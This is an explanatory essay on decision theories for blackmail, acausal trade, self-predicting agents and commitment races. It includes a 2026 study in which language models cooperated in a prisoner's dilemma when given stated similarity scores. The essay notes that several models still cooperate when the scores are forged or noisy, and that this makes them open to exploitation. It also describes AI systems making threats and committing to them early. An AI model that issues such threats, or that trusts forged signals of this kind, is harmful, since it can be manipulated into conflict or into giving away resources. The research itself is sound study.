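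Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most human agents can avoid supposing anything impossible, because few people know exactly what procedure they follow. Someone who doesn't know can suppose that "the procedure I use, whatever it is" outputs "pay". This is possible, since she could have used a different procedure. Schwarz suggested a similar reading. The difficulty remains for an agent who is certain which function she computes, as an artificial agent with access to its own source code might be.

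For such agents, Kocurek proposes treating the supposition as a change in what the agent's own terms mean. A theorist can then describe her with coherent probabilities, even though what she supposes is impossible in her own language. Which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on the context. Kocurek, who accepts CDT, concludes that the problem is solvable but that the best solution is still an open question.

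For blackmail, it seems enough for an agent to suppose that she uses a different procedure, because a blackmailer who had studied a different sort of person would have made a different prediction. That supposition seems too weak for trade between strangers. If the agent had used a different procedure, a stranger in another galaxy who independently came to reason as she actually does would still reason that way. For the stranger's choice to change too, the agent has to suppose that the function they share has a different output, which is the impossible supposition again.

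### Whether two systems compute the same function

MacAskill questions whether there is always a fact about which function a system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The calculator computes the negative of each answer if the sign means the same there as here, but it computes the ordinary function if the sign's meaning is reversed. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machine itself determines which description is correct. If the same is true of a predictor's simulation, whether an FDT agent should take one box depends on an arbitrary choice about how to read the simulation's symbols.

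One answer is that the choice of description makes no difference here, because the foreign calculator's display depends on the sum under either one, and FDT requires only dependence. MacAskill expects the same problem in any account of dependence, because on most theories of computation a physical process runs many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's procedure under one of these descriptions, she would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice. Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this and calls it one of the main obstacles. He adds that anyone who thinks suffering depends on what a brain computes needs such an account too.

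Many predictors don't model the agent. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and a predictor relies on nationality alone. On the most natural reading of FDT, the prediction is merely correlated with the agent's choice, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. MacAskill objects that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

Demski is not sure that people should take one box against such a crude predictor. He also suggests there may be a weak dependence even here. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influences how they choose. If the agent is one of them, she may have to imagine the other readers choosing differently when she imagines doing so herself, though this may not be enough to change the forecast.

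Ignoring such correlations gives a sensible result for blackmail. If a blackmailer threatens everyone of some nationality because most of them pay, one person's refusal will not change the blackmailer's opinion of the group. An FDT agent of that nationality pays the $1,000, since refusing would cost her $1,000,000 and would not have prevented the threat.

MacAskill also imagines turning a simple physical cause into a sophisticated predictor in small steps. At some point, a tiny change would make FDT switch from taking two boxes to taking one, which he finds implausible. Demski replies that every theory that maximises expected value switches abruptly when one option's value overtakes another's. That reply works if dependence grows gradually as the predictor improves, but FDT does not yet have a measure of partial dependence.

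### A miserable life for one's father's sake

In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, a woman is deciding whether to have children. She knows that having them would make her miserable, but she would rather live miserably than not exist. She also has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well have had none, and she would not exist. So under FDT, she should have children.

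To put invented numbers on this, let a happy life be worth 10 to her, a miserable life 4 and non-existence 0. Let d be the probability that her father would have stayed childless if FDT had recommended it. She calculates:

Having children: 4

Staying childless: (1 − d) × 10

She has children if d is above 60%. A causal agent with the same father treats her existence as settled, so she stays childless and gets 10.

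A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the story is inconsistent. If her father chose misery for this reason, then so did his father, and so on back through the family. The first ancestor would have had no such reason to have children, so he would have stayed childless and the family would never have existed. Schwarz answered that the case requires only that the father would probably have chosen as FDT recommends, so nothing in it is impossible.

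The comparison also changes if each woman's father followed the same theory as she does. Fathers who followed CDT would mostly stay childless, so most of the women who would have followed CDT would never exist, while the women who follow FDT would exist and be miserable. But Schwarz's case specifies that the father followed FDT. With such a father, a woman does better if she follows CDT, because she benefits from his choice without making the same sacrifice. This is a real disadvantage of choosing for everyone who runs one's procedure.

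### Which problems count as fair

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT appears to do at least as well as its rivals in all "fair" problems, meaning those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They limit the claim to fair problems because somebody can always invent a problem that rewards a particular theory.

They admit that they cannot yet make this definition precise. A game might punish anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses, while a causal agent might win. They think it would be fairer to compare the FDT agent with a causal agent who must act differently from a copy of herself, but they know of no general way to construct such equivalent problems. Procreation raises a similar question about fairness, because the father runs the FDT agent's procedure but not the causal agent's.

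Schwarz objects that the definition relies on an unexplained notion of dependence. If the relevant dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. Causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz acknowledges a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

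Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection to the causal theorist's appeal to dominance, which assumes that the agent should hold the prediction fixed. If she instead holds fixed the link between the prediction and her procedure, one-boxing does better. Both objections seem right to me, and they leave the two sides without a neutral way to compare how well each choice does.

In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski describes a setting that makes the claim precise. In a decision tree with one player and known probabilities, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value from the start, and the tree cannot represent a reward for following a particular theory. But he acknowledges that this leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about logical facts. The argument therefore supports FDT's policy selection much more than its claims about twins and distant partners.

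Advocates of FDT also look for problems in which CDT's advice seems wrong even to people who would take both boxes. In Death in Damascus, a case that Gibbard and Harper made popular, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written in his book which city he will visit, and his predictions are perfect. She values survival at $1,000,000 and can flee to Aleppo for $1,000. An FDT agent imagines that the book will list whichever city she chooses, so she stays and saves the $1,000.

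A causal agent has trouble deciding. If she expects to stay in Damascus, she thinks Death will be there and that she would survive in Aleppo, but if she expects to flee to Aleppo, she thinks she would survive in Damascus. James Joyce proposed a procedure in which she revises her expectations until both options look equally good, which happens when she thinks she is 50.05% likely to stay. She then chooses with something like a mental coin toss, which Death has foreseen.

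Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and is trying to escape Death, who can predict her choices. She is offered a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict the coin, so using it would give her a real 50% chance of survival. She turns it down because the hypothetical scenarios she uses to compare her options already give her about a 50% chance without it, even though she believes that without it she will certainly die. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational". Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT gets such cases wrong.

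### Partners who are only partly alike

In blackmail, the blackmailer's model of the agent clearly connects her choice with the blackmailer's prediction. In acausal trade, the partners may have different goals, beliefs and ways of thinking, and they may not have modelled each other in any detail. In that case, no obvious function produces both choices. Soares and Levinstein say that a full statement of FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to future work.

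The examples in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper leave open how strict that account should be. In their formula, the agent's procedure takes her model of the world as an input, and that model includes what she values, so two agents with different goals run the procedure on different inputs. Their graph for the smoking case has one variable for the procedure's output if she likes smoking and another for its output if she mildly dislikes it. When she imagines changing the first, she holds the second fixed. If a distant partner with different goals counts as a separate variable in the same way, an FDT agent has no more reason to give that partner anything than a causal agent does.

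Elsewhere, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept a looser similarity. They imagine ten people who can each spend $1,000 to vote and will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. They argue that FDT agents would vote because each recognises that the others reason in the same way. Ten real people are very unlikely to have identical beliefs and values, so the argument applies to them only if being alike in the relevant respects is enough.

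Whether to trade depends on how much weight to give such likeness. In the earlier example, where each gift uses 1 unit and produces 3, an agent should give if her giving raises the probability that her partner gives by more than one third. Under FDT, the increase is zero if the partner is a wholly separate variable and 100 percentage points if the partner is an exact copy. An evidential agent can estimate the cases in between from the correlation between their choices. An FDT agent cannot rely on correlation alone, because paying in response to the termite letter is also correlated with good news, and she has to ignore that correlation. She needs to know how much of the correlation with her partner comes from a function they share. Nobody has yet worked out how to calculate that for agents who are only partly alike.

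## Formal models in which the agent predicts itself

An agent could learn from experience how far a partner's choice depends on its own, as it learns everything else about the world, instead of working this out in advance. It would then need a model of the world that includes itself. Researchers in artificial intelligence have developed several formal models of this kind, and most are better at explaining cooperation between similar agents than at protecting agents from blackmail.

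### Evidence from the next act or from the whole plan

Everitt and colleagues extended EDT and CDT from single choices to long sequences, in which an agent acts, observes the result and acts again. The agent's model includes probabilities for its own future acts, which depend on a hidden state of the environment. Let h be everything the agent has done and observed so far, a its next act, π its policy for the rest of its life, and e its next observation. There are three ways to predict e:

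Action-evidential: P(e | h, a)

Policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, π)

Causal: P(e | h, do(a))

EDT has two versions because an evidential agent can treat either its next act or its whole plan as evidence about the hidden state. CDT has only one version because intervening on the whole plan, do(π), gives the same prediction of the next observation as intervening on the next act, do(a). The later acts in the plan come too late to affect that observation, and intervening on them gives the agent no evidence about the hidden state.

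The two evidential versions disagree in a case about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, or skip the doctor and perhaps meet a kitten later. Both versions would leave the kitten alone, since petting it would be evidence of infection. The policy-evidential agent treats this plan as evidence from the start that it is probably healthy, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't count what it would do with a kitten as evidence until it meets one, so it pays the doctor. A causal agent pays the doctor and pets the kitten.

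A policy-evidential agent is not updateless, because its formula still contains h. Like other evidential agents, it would rather not see inside Newcomb's opaque box. It also cannot make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable whenever it rains, a possibility that Everitt and colleagues consider. Their definition allows only plans that the agent would still want to carry out, and after rain the improbable act would seldom be the best one. For the same reason, the agent cannot plan to refuse a blackmailer. All three versions pay when the letter arrives in mechanical blackmail.

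Everitt and colleagues also found that CDT's advice depends on how one describes the problem. A modeller can merge all the hidden states into one and treat the remaining uncertainty as chance, without changing the probability of any sequence of acts and observations. EDT's advice stays the same, but CDT now gives the same advice as action-evidential EDT, so it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist can reply that the new description gets the causes wrong, since it makes the act influence what is in the box. But the agent cannot tell from its observations which description is right, and Everitt and colleagues knew of no general principle for choosing one.

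### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the action-evidential version into a general theory of learning. Where AIXI's hypotheses predict only its observations, each hypothesis here is a "universe" that generates the agent's actions as well as its observations, and may contain other agents who are making predictions about it. The agent gives every universe a weight. Before acting, it works out how the weights would change if it took each available act:

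New weight of a universe = old weight × (probability that universe gave to the act) ÷ (average probability of the act across all universes)

The agent uses the new weights to predict what it would observe, and chooses the act with the highest expected reward. It then updates on that act, and again on what it observes. An earlier design, Self-AIXI, also predicts its own actions, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own actions.

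An agent of the newer kind acts as if its choice determined which universe it lives in. It is uncertain which policy it is running, so every act is possible as far as it knows. Unlike an FDT agent, it therefore never has to suppose that a fixed computation had a different output. Like any evidential agent, it must always keep some of this uncertainty.

### The grain of truth

An agent's beliefs in this framework contain a grain of truth if it gives the true universe some positive weight at the start. In that case, a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that its predictions converge on the truth, even if the world keeps changing.

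This condition is hard to meet because the true universe includes the agent, and what the agent does depends on its starting weights. Changing the weights to include the true universe may therefore change which universe is true. The same problem arises with two agents. Suppose Alice's best policy is missing from the list of policies that Bob considers possible. If Bob adds it, his beliefs change, and so may his own best policy, which may now be missing from Alice's list. If she adds that policy, her best policy may change again. They need a list that already contains the best policies of agents who use that list.

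The list of all computer programs is not enough for an agent to predict itself because, as with AIXI, no program can carry out the agent's own calculations. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues got around this problem in 2015 with the reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program can consult the same oracle.

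A program can ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would therefore be wrong. But the oracle can answer at random, saying yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the rules allow either answer in that case.

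With a reflective oracle, agents can consider universes that contain agents like themselves and still give some weight to the true universe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which predicts the next symbol in universes whose inhabitants can consult it. This inductor is closer to the original universal prior, but it requires every agent to start with the same weights and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

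No computer can fully implement either device. Both also require all the agents to consult the same oracle, which makes their predictions about one another consistent from the start. This is a large assumption to make about strangers in distant galaxies, because much of the difficulty for them is reaching consistent predictions.

### Why simple universes contain similar agents

The framework gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, which links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about others. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to specify. Specifying two unrelated agents of this kind takes about 2,000 bits, while specifying two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000. A universe with two copies therefore gets vastly more weight than any one universe with two unrelated agents.

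The preference for simplicity gives the copy a non-negligible starting weight, but it does not make the agent nearly certain that its partner is a copy. There are about 2^1,000 different programs of that length, and the unrelated partners together may have as much weight as the copy.

The same idea gives a measure of partial likeness, which FDT still lacks:

Similarity = log₂ [weight of the universe ÷ (weight of the agent's policy × weight of its environment)]

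The similarity between an agent and its environment, which includes the other agents, is roughly the number of bits saved by describing the two together instead of separately. It is zero if the agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are independent. If two agents of 1,000 bits each share a 600-bit routine, describing both takes about 1,400 bits instead of 2,000, so their similarity is about 600 bits.

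*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a prior of this type always links the agent to its environment, and that for any limit on similarity, some pairs exceed it. But the theorem does not show that a particular stranger is similar to the agent. The measure also counts every kind of shared structure, so a high score does not guarantee that one agent's giving is evidence of the other's. For example, two agents might share 600 bits of code for recognising faces but bargain in completely different ways.

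### How twins learn to cooperate

One of the framework's examples has two identical agents playing the prisoner's dilemma over and over. Each sees what the other did in earlier rounds and cares only about the current one. The payoffs are those of the twins' dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection 1 and lone defection 3. Neither agent knows at first that the other is its copy. Let q be the probability it gives to this, and let c be the probability that an unrelated partner would cooperate:

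Cooperating: 2 × [q + (1 − q) × c]

Defecting: 1 + 2 × (1 − q) × c

The difference is 2q − 1, so the agent cooperates once it is more than 50% sure that it is playing a copy. Each round in which the two make the same choice raises q. If α is the agent's starting probability that its partner is a copy, and m is the chance that a randomly chosen policy would have produced the agent's record so far, then:

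q = α ÷ [α + (1 − α) × m]

To illustrate with invented figures, let α be 10%. Suppose 5% of policies always defect, and in each round half of the other policies still defecting switch to cooperation.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance a random policy would have defected throughout | Probability that the partner is a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | defect |
| 1 | 52.5% | 17% | defect |
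| 2 | 28.8% | 28% | defect |
| 3 | 16.9% | 40% | defect |
| 4 | 10.9% | 50.4% | cooperate |

Both agents defect four times and cooperate from then on. They learn that they are alike by watching each other defect. If α were below about 4.8%, q would never reach 50%, and they would defect forever.

Partners in acausal trade have no such record of past rounds, so m is 1 and q equals α. In this game, each would have to start out more than 50% sure that the other was a copy. The example shows how similar agents who meet repeatedly could come to trust each other, but an agent that will never observe its partner has to rely entirely on its prior.

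A dualistic agent can reach the same result through a false belief. If it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does, it will cooperate in order to cause its partner to cooperate. It then behaves identically to an agent that models itself, but only the self-modeling agent has the right explanation.

### Equilibrium when choices go together

Players are in a Nash equilibrium if none of them could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation between twins is not a Nash equilibrium, since either would gain by defecting alone. An embedded equilibrium drops the assumption that the others would keep their strategies. Instead, the players share a probability distribution over universes, which describes how their policies are correlated. When a player considers an act she would never take, she uses this distribution to infer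 what the others would be doing. If the distribution allows only matching choices, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, the players can have different beliefs. Each player's policy must be best according to her own beliefs, and nothing that happens may contradict them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that agents with a grain of truth get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium when they play a game repeatedly and see each other's moves. If they all start with the same beliefs, their behaviour also gets close to an embedded equilibrium.

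These definitions depend heavily on what the players believe about acts they never take. Suppose two players both expect mutual cooperation with probability 1 − ε, where ε is tiny. The first assigns the remaining ε to mutual defection. She is certain that her partner will do whatever she does, so she prefers cooperating, which is worth 2, to defecting, which is worth 1. The second assigns the remaining ε to defecting while her partner cooperates. She expects 3 from defecting, so she defects. As ε shrinks to zero, the two players' expectations become identical, but they still disagree about what to do. The framework avoids FDT's impossible suppositions by relying on these small probabilities, which come from the prior.

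When rewards are uncertain and agents can't see everything, any set of deterministic policies in any environment is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs, so the concept rules out almost nothing. Like AIXI with a dogmatic prior, an agent may keep to its usual policy because it would take any departure as evidence that it lives in a terrible universe. An agent that has always given in to threats could go on believing that refusing would be disastrous, even if every threat was a bluff.

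### After the threat has arrived

One has to infer the framework's implications for blackmail from its decision rule. The agent predicts the results of each act given everything it has observed, so in mechanical blackmail it pays once the letter has arrived, like any other evidential agent. It also pays after receiving the termite letter, because paying shifts weight towards universes in which the house has no termites.

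Planning ahead does not help, because the agent's policy must be best after every possible history, including those that contain a letter. A commitment device like the bank's block would still work if the agent got one in time. Accurate mutual prediction makes the target worse off, because a blackmailer who reasons in the same way and has a grain of truth will come to predict the target's payments reliably.

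Deterrence could give the agent a reason to refuse if it faces repeated threats, but not if it faces only one blackmailer. Refusing costs $999,000 more than paying, and each future blackmailer it deters would have taken $1,000. If refusing now makes later predictions of refusal more likely, the agent should refuse when it expects to deter more than 999 future blackmailers.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the action-evidential rule partly because it permits cooperation between similar agents, and partly because today's AI models also learn to predict what follows from what. It sets aside FDT and the policy-evidential rule because they are hard to formalise for long sequences of choices. It also argues that CDT suits an agent that is separate from the system it is modelling, because the agent's act then comes from outside that system. An embedded agent's act is an event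 within the universe, so the agent predicts less well if it ignores what the act indicates.

This is a good argument for treating one's acts as evidence when making predictions. It doesn't follow that one should choose whichever act has the best predicted result, and in the termite letter case, an agent that predicts correctly and chooses this way loses money. The framework reproduces FDT's advice about twins, but it has no equivalent of policy selection, which an agent needs to refuse a blackmailer once the letter has arrived.

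### Sets of hypotheses and the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel instead assume that an embedded agent cannot hold a complete description of the universe, because it is smaller than the universe it is part of. None of its hypotheses will therefore be exactly true. Their theory, infra-Bayesianism, allows a hypothesis to describe some features of the world and leave the rest open.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of the usual single one, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The agent judges each policy by its expected value under the least favourable distribution in the set. Suppose it knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. A picnic is worth 10 if the day is dry and nothing if it rains, and a museum is worth 5 either way. The picnic's expected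 value could be as low as 4, so the agent chooses the museum. The agent can still have an ordinary prior over many such hypotheses and learn which ones hold.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism applies infra-Bayesianism to embedded agents. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computations. The agent cannot work out what every program would output, so it treats these outputs as uncertain too. An operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if a different output would have required a different physical state. For example, it is running 6288 + 1048 if some calculator's display depends on the answer.

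The agent can apply this test only to outputs it leaves open. Kosoy says that if the agent used ordinary probabilities, almost every program would count as running all the time, as would a sum whose answer the agent already knows. The agent therefore needs Knightian uncertainty about program outputs, including its own future choices. It finds itself in the world by asking where the universe runs the agent's source code, and on which inputs.

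The agent chooses by comparing policies that its source code might follow. For each policy, it disregards the possibilities in which the code does something else and judges the policy by the worst of those that remain. The result resembles FDT. Against a perfect blackmailer, the only possibility left under a policy of paying is that the letter comes and the agent loses $1,000, while under a policy of refusing no letter comes and it loses nothing, so it refuses. It cooperates with an exact twin because the universe runs the same code in both places.

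The bridge transform defines precisely what it means for something in the world to depend on a computation, an idea that FDT assumes. But the result depends on the joint belief about physics and computations in the hypothesis, so the agent still needs some reason to believe that the blackmailer's prediction would have been different if the agent's code had been different.

Worst-case reasoning also leads to different choices about strangers, as two examples inferred from the rule suggest. Suppose a hypothesis specifies only that the blackmailer wrongly threatens between 0% and 0.15% of refusers. An agent that thought all these rates equally likely would expect to lose $750 by refusing, so it would refuse rather than pay the $1,000. An infra-Bayesian agent uses the worst rate, at which a refuser loses $1,500 on average, so it pays. It is similarly cautious about trade. If giving means losing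 1 unit and its hypothesis leaves the partner's response entirely open, the worst case is that it gets nothing back, so it keeps the unit.

### Simulators, and the trouble with existing

The bridge transform also lets the theory do without bridge rules. It locates the agent wherever the agent's code runs, so simulators no longer gain an advantage under the universal prior by making the agent's observations easier to locate.

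Kosoy also wants to be rid of bridge rules because the extra bits they require can do much more harm when an agent has to act than when it only has to predict. An idealised predictor needs only a few hundred mistakes to make up for a few hundred extra bits. But in a game where the agent earns a reward only by entering the right password, each extra digit adds only a little to the description of the password while multiplying the number of guesses needed.

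The main objection to the theory is that its agents' values must obey a monotonicity principle: with the outputs of all computations held fixed, running more computations can never make the universe worse. Kosoy illustrates this with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. It may prefer either colour, but it must rank having neither experience worst and having both best. Such an agent must regard death as the worst possible outcome and can never regard an additional copy of itself as bad, whatever the copy experiences.

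This would make some threats useless. A simulator could not frighten the agent by threatening to create copies of it and make them suffer, because the agent would not count their existence as a loss. No threat would be worse than a threat to destroy the agent.

Human values do not seem to work like this, since people can easily imagine fates worse than death. When a reader asked how the theory could describe humans, Kosoy said she did not know and listed some possible solutions. One commenter speculated that evolution gave people an exaggerated aversion to certain kinds of suffering, and that a preference for not existing is a side effect. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still considered the clash with human preferences the strongest objection to it. Every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange, but the theory was still her best guess about how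 embedded agents should learn.

### A single number for similarity

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) offers a much simpler model. It reduces the likeness between two players to a number b between 0 and 1, the probability that if one of them switches strategy the other makes the same switch. Otherwise the other stays put. Players who all follow the same strategy are in a similarity equilibrium if none of them would gain by switching on these terms. In the twins' dilemma:

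If both defect, each gets 1, and a player who switches to cooperating expects 2b.

If both cooperate, each gets 2, and a player who switches to defecting expects 1 × b + 3 × (1 − b) = 3 − 2b.

When b is below one half, mutual defection is stable and mutual cooperation is not. Above one half, the reverse is true. The threshold is the same as for the embedded twins, who cooperate once they are more than 50% sure of playing a copy. In the trade where each giver gives up 1 unit to produce 3, the same calculation gives a threshold of one third, as it did for the evidential agent.

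At b = 0 the concept is the same as a Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy. At b = 1 the players always choose identically, so they must choose the shared strategy that is best for them all. In between, a two-player equilibrium falls short of that best outcome by at most (1 − b) times the gap between a player's highest and lowest payoffs. In the twins' dilemma the gap is 3, so at b = 0.9 each player gets within 0.3 of the best shared result. The guarantee weakens quickly in larger groups. With 11 players who are each 90% similar, the possible shortfall is 65% of the gap.

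Some games have no similarity equilibrium for values of b between 0 and 1. The concept also applies only to symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and payoffs, so it covers twins and evenly matched traders but not blackmail, where one party threatens and the other decides whether to pay. A causal theorist would reject the concept because one player's switch does not cause the other's.

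Its proposers mean it mainly as a description of how language models reason, and they tested nine models in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to its opponent, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of samples when the stated similarity was 80%, then fell back to zero. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

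The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly out of self-interest, though they appealed to superrationality more often as the stated similarity rose. But some of them may have responded more to the number itself than to any evidence behind it. The researchers then told five models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to it. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated at a stated similarity of 100%. Anyone who could forge such a score could use it to get cooperation from these models and give nothing in return.

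## Telling threats from offers when both sides can commit

A policy of refusing protects a target only from blackmailers who predict her response and don't threaten people who would refuse. The usual argument for refusing assumes that the blackmailer's choice depends on her policy and that her policy doesn't depend on his choice. But a blackmailer can also choose a policy, including one of making the threat whether or not she would refuse.

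Suppose both parties get 0 if he makes no threat. If he threatens and she pays, he gains 1 and she loses 1. If he threatens and she refuses, he carries out the threat and each loses 10. His payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Target pays | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer threatens only those who would pay | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Blackmailer threatens regardless | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Two pairs of policies are stable, meaning that neither party would gain by changing policy alone. In the first, the blackmailer threatens only targets who would pay, and the target refuses to pay. He would lose 10 by threatening her anyway, and she would lose 1 by switching to paying. In the second, he threatens her whether or not she would pay, and she pays. She would lose another 9 by refusing, and he already has the most he can get.

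If the target's policy doesn't depend on the blackmailer's, he has no reason to threaten regardless, because threatening only payers earns him just as much from payers and avoids the losses from refusers. But the target can also make her policy depend on his. She might pay only blackmailers who threaten regardless, and refuse all others. She then loses 1 instead of 10 against a blackmailer who threatens regardless, and still loses nothing against one who checks first. A blackmailer who meets such a target gains 1 by threatening regardless and nothing by checking first, so her policy rewards him for not adapting to it. In the comments on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a member of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that this makes the two parties' problems symmetric, since each wants a fixed policy that the other will adapt to.

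Updateless decision theory (UDT) does not settle whether the target or the blackmailer should adapt to the other. If the target thinks there is a probability q that the blackmailer threatens regardless of her policy, she expects to lose 10q by refusing and 1 by paying, so she refuses when q is below 10%. If the blackmailer thinks that a share r of targets would pay someone who threatens regardless, and that the rest refuse everyone, he expects to earn r − 10(1 − r) by threatening regardless, which is positive when r is above about 91%. Each party has to estimate the other's policy, which itself depends on a similar estimate.

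Functional decision theory (FDT) leaves the same gap. A target who follows FDT refuses to pay if her graph makes the blackmailer's policy depend on her output, and pays if it treats his policy as fixed. If he also follows FDT, and each one's graph makes the other's policy depend on their own, he threatens regardless, she refuses, and each loses 10.

### The race to commit first

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose acts entirely by their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Each gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw out her steering wheel wins because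 the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

An agent is first in the race to commit if it fixed its policy before thinking about the other agent's, and clock time matters little. An agent in a distant galaxy could therefore win against one that lived a billion years earlier. All the agents would do better if they learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

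Even purely defensive commitments can lead to conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but disagree about what counts as bullying. The first objects to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. The second objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose they have 100 units to divide and the second can use only 50 of them. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, while the Nash solution gives each 50. If the first demands 67 and the second demands 50, each regards the other as a bully, and they fight.

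Kokotajlo is not sure this will be a serious problem. But he recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and says he is now glad that he could not bind himself.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* presents a reply from Yudkowsky. One person proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. A responder who considers $5 fair accepts an offer of $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so he gains nothing by being greedy, but the responder still gets $4 most of the time. If the proposer offers $1, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9.

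In the blackmail game, the target using the same method pays slightly less often than 10 times in 11. The blackmailer then loses a little on average by threatening her, so he has no reason to do it. If he has already committed to threatening her regardless, she loses about 1.8 on average, compared with 10 if she always refused and 1 if she always paid. The method also makes conflict over the 100 units less frequent. An agent that thinks 50 is fair accepts a demand for 67 nearly 75% of the time, so the two sides fight about a quarter of the time.

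This method has problems when bargaining lasts several rounds. If the responder will still consider a fair offer after rejecting an unfair one, a proposer can ask for $9 first, get it about half the time, and settle for $5 otherwise, for an average of about $7. If the responder refuses all later offers, she misses good deals when the proposer has honestly changed his mind. The method also does not follow from any existing theory. When a commenter asked for a formal derivation, another recalled Yudkowsky saying that finding one was an open problem.

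The deeper objection is that the method deters only people who adapt to it. A proposer can use the same reasoning to punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from his, which gives the responder a reason to adapt to him. In a discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto, a member of the Center on Long-Term Risk, says he has read no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would converge on compatible notions of fairness. Some asymmetries may favour targets, who could cooperate with one another against blackmailers, but Soto thinks other asymmetries favour the blackmailers.

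An agent could also fix its policy before it models anyone else, to try to avoid being influenced. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed this, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might still benefit from making an exception for opponents who committed before foreseeing the exception, and that would restart the race. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes that an agent revise its prior and reconsider its commitments when it discovers a possibility it had never considered. This could undo some naive commitments, but it gives blackmailers a reason to be stubborn if learning about stubborn blackmailers can make an agent give in when it would otherwise have refused.

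### Where an offer ends and a threat begins

An agent who refuses every conditional demand to protect herself from blackmail also gives up acausal trade, which consists of conditional demands. Suppose a distant partner will produce 3 units for her if she gives up 1, and nothing otherwise. A blackmailer will leave her alone if she gives up 1, and will destroy 3 of her units otherwise. In both cases, complying leaves her 2 units better off than refusing, but a policy of complying with both invites blackmail.

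*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to extortion gives others a reason to extort, whereas successful bargaining gives nobody a reason to do harm. To use this difference to tell threats from offers, the agent needs a baseline level of welfare. A penalty for refusing counts as harm if it pushes welfare below that level.

One candidate for the baseline is what would have happened without the interaction. The distant partner is then making an offer, because he would have produced nothing for her, while the blackmailer is making a threat, because he would have left her units alone. But this baseline also classes very unfair proposals as offers. Without the interaction, neither person would have a share of the $10, so a proposer who demands $9 is making an offer. An agent who accepts all offers will take the remaining $1, and anyone who knows this will demand $9 or more.

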